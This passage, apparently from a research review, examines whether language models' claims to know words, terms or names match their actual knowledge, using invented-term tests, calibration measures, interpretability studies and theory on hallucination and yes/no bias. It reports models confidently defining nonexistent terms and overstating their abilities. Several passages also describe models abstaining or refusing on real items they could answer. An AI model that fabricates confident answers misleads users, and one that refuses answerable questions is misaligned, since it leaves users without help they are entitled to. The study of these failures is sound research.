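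To exclude names that already existed, Jung and Gonen searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books and academic papers, and removed the 28.3% that appeared at least once. They then cut some of the remaining names so that no pattern appeared too often.

A few real terms were probably included by mistake, particularly since Dolma's data ends in 2023. Jung and Gonen therefore ran two more checks on a sample of 2,260 items. A model with access to Google Search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Excluding either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

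Many of the terms consist entirely of real words, so they are less clearly meaningless than a string like *botezar*. One is *levamisole dermatitis*. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could reasonably guess at a meaning. Jung and Gonen allow for this by counting a reply as an abstention if it makes clear that it is only a guess, and as an error if it describes the item as real without enough doubt or qualification.

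The models could answer in their own words rather than with yes or no. A judge model, which agreed well with human markers in a trial, checked whether each reply was an abstention. The judge needed no reference definitions, because any confident definition of an invented term is wrong.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Jung and Gonen asked the models whether an item existed, using wordings such as "Is X a real term?" and "Have you heard of the term X?". The second wording is close to the "Do you know X?" of a yes/no self-report. In other questions, they asked what the item meant.

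Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they wrongly accepted 16.2% of the items when asked whether an item existed, and explained 33.4% as if they were real when asked what an item meant. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, since it accepted 46.5% of the items and explained 86.7%. Without it, the averages are 10.2% and 22.8%, so the second is still more than twice the first. All six models made more errors on the question about meaning.

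Jung and Gonen tested more models on a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. For some of these models, the table shows the share of items each one treated as real.

| Model | Terms: "Does it exist?" | Terms: "What does it mean?" | Names: "Does it exist?" | Names: "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
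| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 17.1% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, accepted 67 of the 1,060 terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 441 when asked what they meant. It therefore explained at least 374 terms as real that it did not accept when asked whether they existed. It was no better with invented terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

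Larger models were not reliably better either. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 11% of the invented terms, compared with 14% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but it explained 51% of them, compared with 26% for the smaller model. Yes/no questions alone would have made the larger model look more careful.

Specialized training had mixed effects. On average across questions about existence, meaning, date and place, the medical model MedGemma treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for a general Gemma model of the same size. The legal model SaulLM treated 90% of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from.

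Jung and Gonen attribute the gap between the two questions to presupposition. A question about meaning presupposes that the item exists, just as "When did you stop smoking?" presupposes that you used to smoke. A model can correctly answer "No" to "Does *pericline circuit* exist?", but when asked "What does *pericline circuit* mean?" it has to reject the assumption that the term exists, and models often fail to do that.

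This is probably only part of the explanation. "When did the term X originate?" also presupposes that the term exists, yet the six open models treated 22.0% of the items as real when asked about dates, and 28.7% when asked about places. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 1.4% of items when asked for a date, compared with 10.0% when asked whether the item existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers than a question about a date or a place. The scoring may also contribute, because a reply that a term has no particular date of origin could count as an abstention even if the model assumed the term existed. A low rate on dates therefore doesn't prove that the model noticed anything wrong.

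These figures are for models without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with a search tool often do better, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. Searching helps less with a rare real term that turns up a few pages, and some hospitals and government agencies can't allow it for privacy or security reasons.

### Rare terms and over-cautious models

Chatbot users are more likely to ask about real terms that a model has rarely encountered in training than about invented ones such as *entermolecule chemistry*. Jung and Gonen tested whether invented items can stand in for these rare ones. They compared the invented items with rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times in Dolma, and with common ones, which appear at least 500 times. They calculated how often the models abstained in each of the 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and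 two kinds of item. Abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare items, but only 0.31 with those for common ones.

This gives some support to the correction for guessing, which assumes that models treat unknown real words like pseudowords. The support is limited because a model may know a rare term, and because the comparison measured whether the models abstained, not whether their answers on the rare terms were correct. A model that treats rare terms like invented ones may refuse to explain some that it could have explained correctly, and those refusals would be false noes.

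Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B correctly abstained most often on invented items, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common real ones. Their good results may therefore come partly from general over-caution. An evaluator needs to test real items alongside invented ones to distinguish this from an ability to recognise inventions.

Abstentions can contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and checked their claims about related subjects. Eleven (17%) included something false or made up.

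### Why a definition has to be marked

A follow-up test that asks a model to define a term can overestimate its knowledge by more than the self-report it is meant to correct, if nobody checks the definitions. When asked "What does X mean?", models explained terms that do not exist, so a fluent definition is not evidence of knowledge until somebody has checked it. An evaluator who asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to define the 1,060 invented terms and counted every confident definition as knowledge would have credited it with knowing 441 of them, when the true number is zero. Asking whether the terms existed would have given 67.

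## Self-reports compared with the same model's record

Pseudowords can expose false claims, but they can't show whether a model's "yes" to a real item is true. To check that, researchers have to compare a model's self-reports with what the same model gets right. Few of these studies use "Do you know X?" questions about words. In most, researchers ask the model for a comparison or a percentage, and many use trivia or programming tasks.

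### Which of two names a model knows better

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measured how widely language models know particular people, tools and other named things. They asked 36 models an open question about each name, and a judge model checked whether each reply contained a specific correct fact that the question had not revealed. A name's score, which they call NameRank, is the share of models that passed.

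Li and Shi also tested whether asking the models directly would give the same result. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each compared 3,350 pairs drawn from 400 real names and 30 fictional ones. For each pair, a model could choose the name it knew more about, or answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. Li and Shi turned each model's choices into a ranking, much as a chess federation ranks players from their wins and losses.

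The three rankings together correlated at about 0.83 with NameRank, and each vendor's ranking correlated at about 0.90 with the others. But each model's ranking had almost no correlation with that model's record on the open questions (between −0.09 and 0.04). Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect how famous a name is, not what the model knows about it.

The 0.83 is probably too high. Individually, the three rankings correlated with NameRank at only 0.53 to 0.61, and averaging rankings that agree so closely should raise the correlation to about 0.6 at most. The two sets of figures may cover different names.

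The models hardly ever claimed to know the fictional names. In 684 comparisons between a fictional name and one the model knew, a model chose the fictional name only once. That test is fairly easy, because the model always had a better choice. When both names were fictional, which is a stronger test, the models answered "neither" 95 to 100% of the time. This counts against the idea that models simply overstate what they know. They were more often too cautious, declining to choose in 14 to 23% of cases where they knew one name and not the other.

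### Why the near-zero correlation is weak evidence

Li and Shi calculated the near-zero correlation only over names that the model knew, so it doesn't measure how well the model separates known names from unknown ones, which is what a yes/no question is supposed to do. A model could separate the two groups perfectly and still get a correlation of zero if it ranked the known names arbitrarily.

The record was also a poor measure of how much a model knew. It appears to be a graded score for how well a reply matched a reference text, and a text with many specific facts is harder to match than one with few. Li and Shi acknowledge that these scores can't show which of two names a model knows in more depth.

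Pairs with one known and one unknown name are a better test. The models chose the name they knew in 63 to 74% of these pairs and the unknown one in 9 to 14%. However, the known name was usually also the more famous one, so a model that simply chose the more famous name would also have done well.

Li and Shi therefore looked at the 109 cases in which the name the model didn't know was the more famous one. If the models had been reporting only fame, they would mostly have chosen that name, but they chose it at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of its cases, and the other two did so in 36% of theirs. Most of the remaining answers were abstentions. The number of cases is small, but the results suggest that the models' reports reflected something about their own knowledge as well as fame.

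Even this may be too generous, because a name counted as unknown if the model had replied "unknown" to the open question, and that reply is itself a self-report. Some of the agreement may therefore be between two self-reports rather than between a self-report and demonstrated knowledge.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that gives a percentage instead of a yes can be wrong in two separate ways. Suppose a model says how likely it is to define each of five words correctly, and a marker then checks its definitions:

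| Word | Stated confidence | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | right |
| B | 90% | wrong |
| C | 85% | right |
| D | 80% | wrong |
| E | 75% | wrong |

*Calibration* is how closely the model's confidence matches its actual success rate. It is poor here, since the model's average confidence is 85% but it defines only 40% of the words. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and here it is fairly good. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The five words make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

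A model that got 40% of the words right and gave 40% as its confidence for every word would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Its percentages would predict the total number of correct answers but wouldn't help identify the errors.

Recent models can show the first pattern in an extreme form. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It gave the 87 that proved suitable an average chance of 62%, but resolved nine (10%). Its estimates still partly distinguished the conjectures it resolved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.71). It resolved four of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

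That AUROC is only a rough estimate because it rests on nine successes, some of them by closely related proofs. Khaitan and colleagues' choice of problems also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model predicts it will solve includes many whose difficulty it underestimated and leaves out those whose difficulty it overestimated.

Overconfidence also appears when researchers choose the tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success, but most distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did seem to be improving. In another experiment,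 models attempted a series of tasks chosen so that they could solve about half, and learned the result of each attempt. On the ninth task, they still expected to succeed more than half the time.

The size of the error varies widely between models. In *Blind Spots*, a 2026 study of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. Completing a task takes more than knowledge, so these figures cannot be applied to a vocabulary count.

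### Training a model to predict its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a 52-billion-parameter model, and trained the model to predict what share would be correct. On new trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 and were very well calibrated.

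The skill carried over unevenly to other kinds of question. After training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but 0.69 for programming and 0.61 for completing stories. Calibration was often poor, and the model gave low probabilities for all the stories. Training on all four kinds of question raised the AUROC to 0.88 for programming and 0.85 for stories. So an evaluator who trained a model only on common words might find its predictions unreliable for medical terms.

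Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their actual accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, although part of the gain may come from reading the estimate directly off the network instead of asking the model for a number.

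On topics unlike those in the training, the predictions followed consistency, or how reliably the model would choose the same option again, more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency and accuracy usually go together, but when a model reliably chose the same wrong answer, the predictions were much too high, which is the same kind of error as a confident false yes.

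### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A model's prediction of whether it will answer correctly can be accurate without reflecting anything specific to that model, because some questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models trained on different text, using about 1,500 questions that only one of the two could answer. The first model gave itself an average 46% chance of being correct on the questions only it could answer, and 41% on those only the other could. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. Predictions based only on general difficulty should not have differed this way, so the models had some self-knowledge, but the differences were only about six points.

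Later studies also found little evidence that a model's own judgments or activations are the best guide to what it knows. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models to judge answers to exam questions, and Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did. Xia and colleagues gave models definitions, asked for the matching words, and tried to predict which words a model would fail to find. The failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted these failures better than a predictor trained on the model's own internal activations.

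Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models a stricter test. They checked whether a model's statements about grammar and likely next words matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, and found that they did not.

The wording of a question can also give clues. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) treated a model's decision to search the web as a sign that it judged its own knowledge insufficient. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of questions about very recent news and only 1% of questions about well-known facts. But 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", and almost none of the others did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when it is needed, the two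 models scored about 0.84 on news questions with such clues and less than 0.6 on those without.

Whether a good prediction comes from self-knowledge or from a word's general difficulty hardly matters for a vocabulary count, but it matters more for comparing models. If two models' self-reports both reflect general difficulty, the reports will look alike even where the models' vocabularies differ.

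### Confidence and repeated answers as warning signs

An evaluator can also look for doubt in a model's answers by asking for a confidence rating or by repeating the question several times to see whether the answers vary. Both methods work poorly when a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning.

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied words that a document defines in its own way. For example, one contract uses "Trademarks" only for the names in an attached list. They also made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote multiple-choice questions that depended on the definitions. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words used in their usual sense.

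The model's stated confidence and the variation among ten repeated answers each flagged its errors with an AUROC of about 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one about 62% of the time. For redefined common words alone, the AUROC was 0.56 for variation and 0.46 for stated confidence, which is no better than guessing.

Repetition failed because the model often repeated its errors. Of the 229 questions it first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to 93 in all ten repeats. Taking the most common of the ten answers corrected only 38% of the errors. Repeated sampling did better in Xia and colleagues' test, where it was one of the best predictors of whether a model would find a word. But it could not have flagged Qwen2.5-72B's answer "isolationism", which never varied.

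Wu and Xiao's test is harsh because the question may give no sign that a common word has a special meaning, and the model may know the ordinary meaning well. Still, ChatGPT may have made a similar mistake about *lavacaras*, if the word looked familiar and had a plausible reading that gave no reason for doubt. Confidence became more informative once a model had the definition. For another model, Jev, the AUROC on the made-up vocabularies rose from 0.64 to 0.82, though the definitions also changed which questions it got wrong.

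### When a graded or trained report beats yes or no

Answers to the bare yes/no question can be scored in much the same way as percentages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks a model "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and compares how often the model says yes for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Google's Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It answered yes for 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was 75.5%, but counting its yeses would have given an estimate of about 91%.

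Those yes/no answers had an AUROC of 0.65. When the same model rated its confidence in its answers on a scale, the AUROC rose to 0.74 because the ratings distinguished between answers that would all have received a yes.

A graded report also lets the evaluator choose how much confidence counts as a yes. In the five-word example, counting any confidence above 50% as a yes gives five yeses, though the model can define only two of the words. A cut-off of 88% gives the correct total of two, but B is then a false yes and C is a false no. The evaluator can find a suitable cut-off only by checking some of the model's definitions, and that cut-off may not work for a different set of words.

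Asking for a number does not always help. Xia and colleagues asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that they could pick the right word from four options. The ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether the models would produce the word. The researchers also asked for a yes or no and measured the probability the model assigned to "yes" before it answered. That probability predicted success better than chance, so some of the information was lost when the model stated its confidence. This method requires access to the model's probabilities.

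*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probability to predict whether seven open models would answer factual questions correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the smallest model to 0.82 for the largest. Training the models to judge their own knowledge raised the AUROC by 0.21 for the smallest but by only 0.01 for the largest, so the benefit depends on how good the untrained report is.

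A model's self-reports can also go out of date when it learns something new. Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B new facts, which raised its accuracy from 39% to 51% but lowered the AUROC of its predictions about its own knowledge from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance. They then trained it to judge its own knowledge, which raised the AUROC to 0.79 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

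## Why a model says yes to what it does not know

Four things could lead a model to say yes to an item it cannot define. The model may infer a meaning from the item's familiar parts, recognise the item without having any facts about it, have been rewarded in training for answering rather than admitting ignorance, or tend to say yes whatever the question. More than one of these may apply to the same answer.

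### Familiar pieces and similar words

An invented string can closely resemble a real word. *Seglo*, for example, differs by one letter from *siglo*, the Spanish for "century". A model that mistook *seglo* for *siglo* would answer yes when asked whether it knows the word, and would define it as a hundred years. *Lavacaras* is a real word whose parts suggest a plausible but wrong meaning.

Martínez and colleagues suggested something similar after seven models accepted many of their Spanish pseudowords. Models read text as tokens, which often don't match whole words, so a pseudoword may share tokens with a real word and lead the model to give that word's meaning. The team also suggested that a pseudoword may be a real word in another language or appear in training texts as a misspelling. If enough people had typed *seglo* for *siglo*, a model could learn what they meant without learning that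 it was a mistake.

Some of the team's results fit these ideas. The models accepted far fewer pseudowords in English, the language of most of their training text, than in Spanish. But tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the three Llama-2 models split text into the same tokens but accepted very different shares of the Spanish pseudowords. More Spanish training text didn't always help either. Spanish made up 2.1% of the training text for Google's PaLM and 0.8% for GPT-3, but PaLM's successor accepted more pseudowords than GPT-3's successor did.

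*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) tested the role of tokens by training small models on the same 10 million words of text. Some read the text letter by letter and others in tokens. The paper then tested whether each model gave a real word a higher probability than an invented one when neither had any context. The models that read tokens struggled to do so. Commercial models learn from vastly more text, so the effect may be much smaller in them.

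Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested whether language models find meaning in the pieces of a string as people do. They gave five models 50 questions that 60 Italian speakers had already answered. Each question asked which of two pseudowords, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning to a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism). The models' choices matched people's 49 to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Only one model, Minerva-7B, was reliably better than chance, and only with one of the two prompts. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a string by its overlapping letter sequences, matched people's choices 66% of the time.

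The models did somewhat better in a second experiment, which gave them one pseudoword and two real words to choose from. Four of the five models agreed with people 56 to 60% of the time, about as often as fastText did.

Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens may contain useful clues. GPT-4o splits the pseudoword *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, an Italian ending meaning "small", but splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which helps. They also think the models may have been trained on too little Italian.

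The models' choices were also unstable. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o made the same choice in all three runs for only 32% of the questions in the first experiment, compared with 25% expected by chance. This counts against the idea that models read a definite meaning into any string that looks like a word. It is weaker evidence about *lavacaras*, which consists of two common words, or about a near copy like *seglo*, because the clues in the Italian pseudowords were faint and people often disagreed about them.

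### Recognition without recall

People often recognise a name without remembering anything about the person. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that language models represent familiarity with a name separately from facts about it.

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents a name as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into thousands of simpler signals. They asked small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The best of them distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

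The "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 2B was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine", so even a small model can distinguish a famous name from a near copy. This is some evidence against the idea that models accept invented items because they confuse them with similar real ones, although the real names in these examples were very well known.

The process seems to work roughly like this:

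1. Early layers combine the tokens of a name into one representation.
2. By the middle layers, a "known" or "unknown" signal is active.
3. In later layers, the parts of the model that retrieve facts draw more heavily on the name if the "known" signal is strong, and less if the "unknown" signal is.
4. The model gives an answer or says that it lacks the information.

The "known" signal can therefore be active when there is no fact to retrieve. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced some invented answers to "misfires" of such a mechanism. In that model, declining to answer is the default, and signals for known names suppress it. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, may be familiar enough to suppress the default even if the model lacks the fact the question asks for. The same could happen with a rare word that many texts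 use but never explain, though neither study tested this.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the signals while the model was answering. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all questions, and it even declined one about a well-known basketball player. Removing the model's ability to produce that signal made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

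They also asked a question close to a yes/no self-report, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and varied the name and type. Gemma 2 2B favoured yes even for names it did not know. Strengthening the "known" signal pushed it a little further towards yes, and strengthening the "unknown" signal for known names pushed it towards no.

The signals therefore influence self-reports, but misfires can't explain most of these false yeses. The researchers chose the "unknown" signal because it was active for names the model did not know, so the signal was usually correct when the model favoured yes.

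Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention such as "I don't know". The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (average AUROC 0.81), but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

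In each model, a small share of the components, typically about 5%, had the most influence on whether the model answered or abstained. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the late components up to threefold reduced wrongly attempted answers from 30% to 20%, but it raised unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongly attempted answers.

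On this account, removing the components that favoured answering should have made the models abstain more, but it changed far more abstentions into answers (31.7%) than answers into abstentions (3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help a model distinguish the two kinds of question.

They then trained a small program to read the influential components directly. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models themselves, and reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models evidently had information that their answers did not reflect. However, the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, and were not about unfamiliar words. The study also counted both "yes" and "no" as answers, so it can't show why a model chooses yes over no.

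A model can also fail to retrieve something it knows, and so might wrongly answer no. Xia and colleagues gave models a definition and the first letter or character of a word they had failed to name. The models produced the word in 20 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and language. When given the first letter of a plausible wrong word instead, they produced that word in 11 to 29% of cases. They almost never produced a pseudoword that the researchers had paired with a definition, so they were not just making up strings to fit the clue. Without the hint, a model may deny knowing the word, as Qwen2.5-72B did with "unilateralism".

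### Training and scoring that reward an answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes some false statements hard to avoid, and that the usual ways of scoring models then discourage "I don't know". Their main theorem connects the ability to generate valid answers with the ability to judge whether an answer is valid.

Judging is measured on a mixture in which half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible wrong ones picked at random. The language model can serve as a judge if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The theorem says that

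*G* ≥ 2*J* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where

- *G* is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong
- *J* is the share of answers in the mixture that it misjudges
- *V* is the largest number of valid answers that any question has
- *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has, and the cut-off is 1/*E*
- *δ* measures miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the cut-off and the total that the training text gives to those same answers.

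The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the questions come from the same distribution in training and testing, and that every answer is either valid or wrong. It applies to any model but is most informative for a base model, which has only learned to predict text, because that training tends to make *δ* small. Errors in the training text would probably cause the model to make more errors.

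In the proof for a single question, an answer is "high" if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and "low" otherwise. The judge makes mistakes on high wrong answers and low valid ones, so 2*J* is the share of wrong answers that are high plus the probability of a low answer in the training text.

Each high wrong answer has a probability of more than 1/*E*, so the share of wrong answers that are high is at most the model's probability of generating a high wrong answer. The probability of a low answer is at most *δ* higher in the training text than in the model. The model's probability of a low answer is the sum of its probabilities for low wrong answers and low valid ones, and the valid ones add at most *V*/*E*. Together, these bounds give 2*J* ≤ *G* + *V*/*E* + *δ*, which is the theorem.

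Birthdays illustrate the result because they follow no pattern. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The meaning of a rare word is a little like a birthday. The word has many plausible wrong definitions, so *V*/*E* is small, and the training text may explain it only once or not at all. The theorem therefore helps explain why a model writes a wrong definition. The comparison is imperfect because word meanings are partly predictable. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, distinguishes one-off details, which lead to unavoidable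 errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

The theorem implies almost nothing about the question "Do you know X? Answer yes or no". The question has one right answer and one wrong one, so *V*/*E* is 1. Since *J* can't be much more than one half, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is about zero or less, and an error rate can't be below zero anyway.

Another of their theorems does cover questions with two options. By this theorem, the error rate must be at least as high as the lowest rate of misjudgement the model could achieve with any parameters and cut-off. But that minimum may be zero, and the theorem does not determine whether the errors will be false yeses or false noes. Both theorems also treat the right answer as fixed in advance, whereas the right answer to "Do you know X?" depends on what the model has learned.

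The argument about scoring is simpler. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model about a penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs nine points, a model with a probability *p* of being right should answer only if

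*p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0

which means only if *p* is above 90%.

This explains why a model might define an unfamiliar word instead of admitting ignorance. It doesn't directly explain a false yes, because "no" is also an answer and can earn the point. Training that discourages "I don't know" might also discourage "No, I don't know that word", but this is a guess. The 2025 paper uses mathematics and the survey of benchmarks to support its claim about scoring, but does not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

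Kalai and colleagues don't think such errors are inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make them. In a summary for OpenAI, they wrote that GPT-5, released in 2025, hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so.

Some training makes a model more likely to say no. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, says that including training examples that encouraged refusals made the model more factual. Too many such examples could make a model say no to things it does know.

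### A general leaning towards yes or no

*Acquiescence* is survey researchers' term for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. A model with the same tendency would often answer yes when asked if it knew a word, whatever the word was.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for a tendency to answer "yes" and reported that in English they tended to answer "no" instead. German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern. The questions, nearly all about the wording or meaning of legal texts, came in several versions. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

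The table gives percentages for the 3,394 English questions, calculated from Braun's counts. The second option in the neutral version corresponds to "no" in the plain yes/no version. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Model | Neutral: second option | Plain yes/no: "no" | "Do you agree?": "yes" | "Do you disagree?": "yes" | Average "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
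| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12% | 29% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

All five models chose "no" in the plain version more often than they chose the second option in the neutral one. Braun interprets this as a bias towards the word "no", but the last three columns suggest otherwise. A consistent model would say yes to either "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?" but not both, so it would say yes 50% of the time on average. GPT-4o was almost exactly consistent, but the other four models said yes well over 50% of the time, which looks like acquiescence.

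Braun counted the "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" as further evidence of a leaning towards "no" because, for four of the five models, they outnumbered choices of the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to that question means agreeing, so those answers should be compared with choices of the option that expressed agreement. All five models chose that option in the neutral version more often than they answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" The neutral version always listed it first, so the models may have favoured it because of its position. The double negative may also have confused some models.

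Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, give better evidence that models lean towards "no". They tested what each of four models knew and sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or said it could not answer. They put each question in two forms, one requiring a yes or no and one offering a choice between two statements that meant the same as yes and no. If a model favours the negative side more in the yes/no form, the form of the question is responsible.

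The leaning toward "no" was strongest when the models lacked the relevant knowledge, and for those questions it appeared in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Song and colleagues conclude that models use "no" as a shortcut when they don't know. Asking a model to reason step by step generally made the leaning stronger. Labelling the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" usually reduced it.

Offering "I don't know" as a third answer also generally helped, but on questions Qwen2.5-7B had shown it could answer, it changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to "I don't know".

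These questions were about facts, so "no" was a poor substitute for "I don't know". But when the question is "Do you know X?", a model that says no because it lacks knowledge is right. This shortcut would therefore prevent false yeses, and it would cause false noes only if the model also applied it to words it could define.

Studies from 2026 suggest that models differ in whether they lean towards yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models questionnaires that included statements worded in opposite directions, to separate a tendency to agree from the model's opinions. Twenty-nine agreed more than people did, but the average difference was only about a quarter of the standard deviation among people. Claude Sonnet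 5 agreed less than people, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite agreed considerably more.

A strong leaning toward one answer could explain the models that gave the same answer to every word, but not why a model says yes to some unknown words and no to others. A fixed preference also doesn't fit Bertin-6b, which apparently switched from all noes to all yeses when the question changed.

### What each explanation predicts

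| Explanation | False yeses | False noes | Direct tests |
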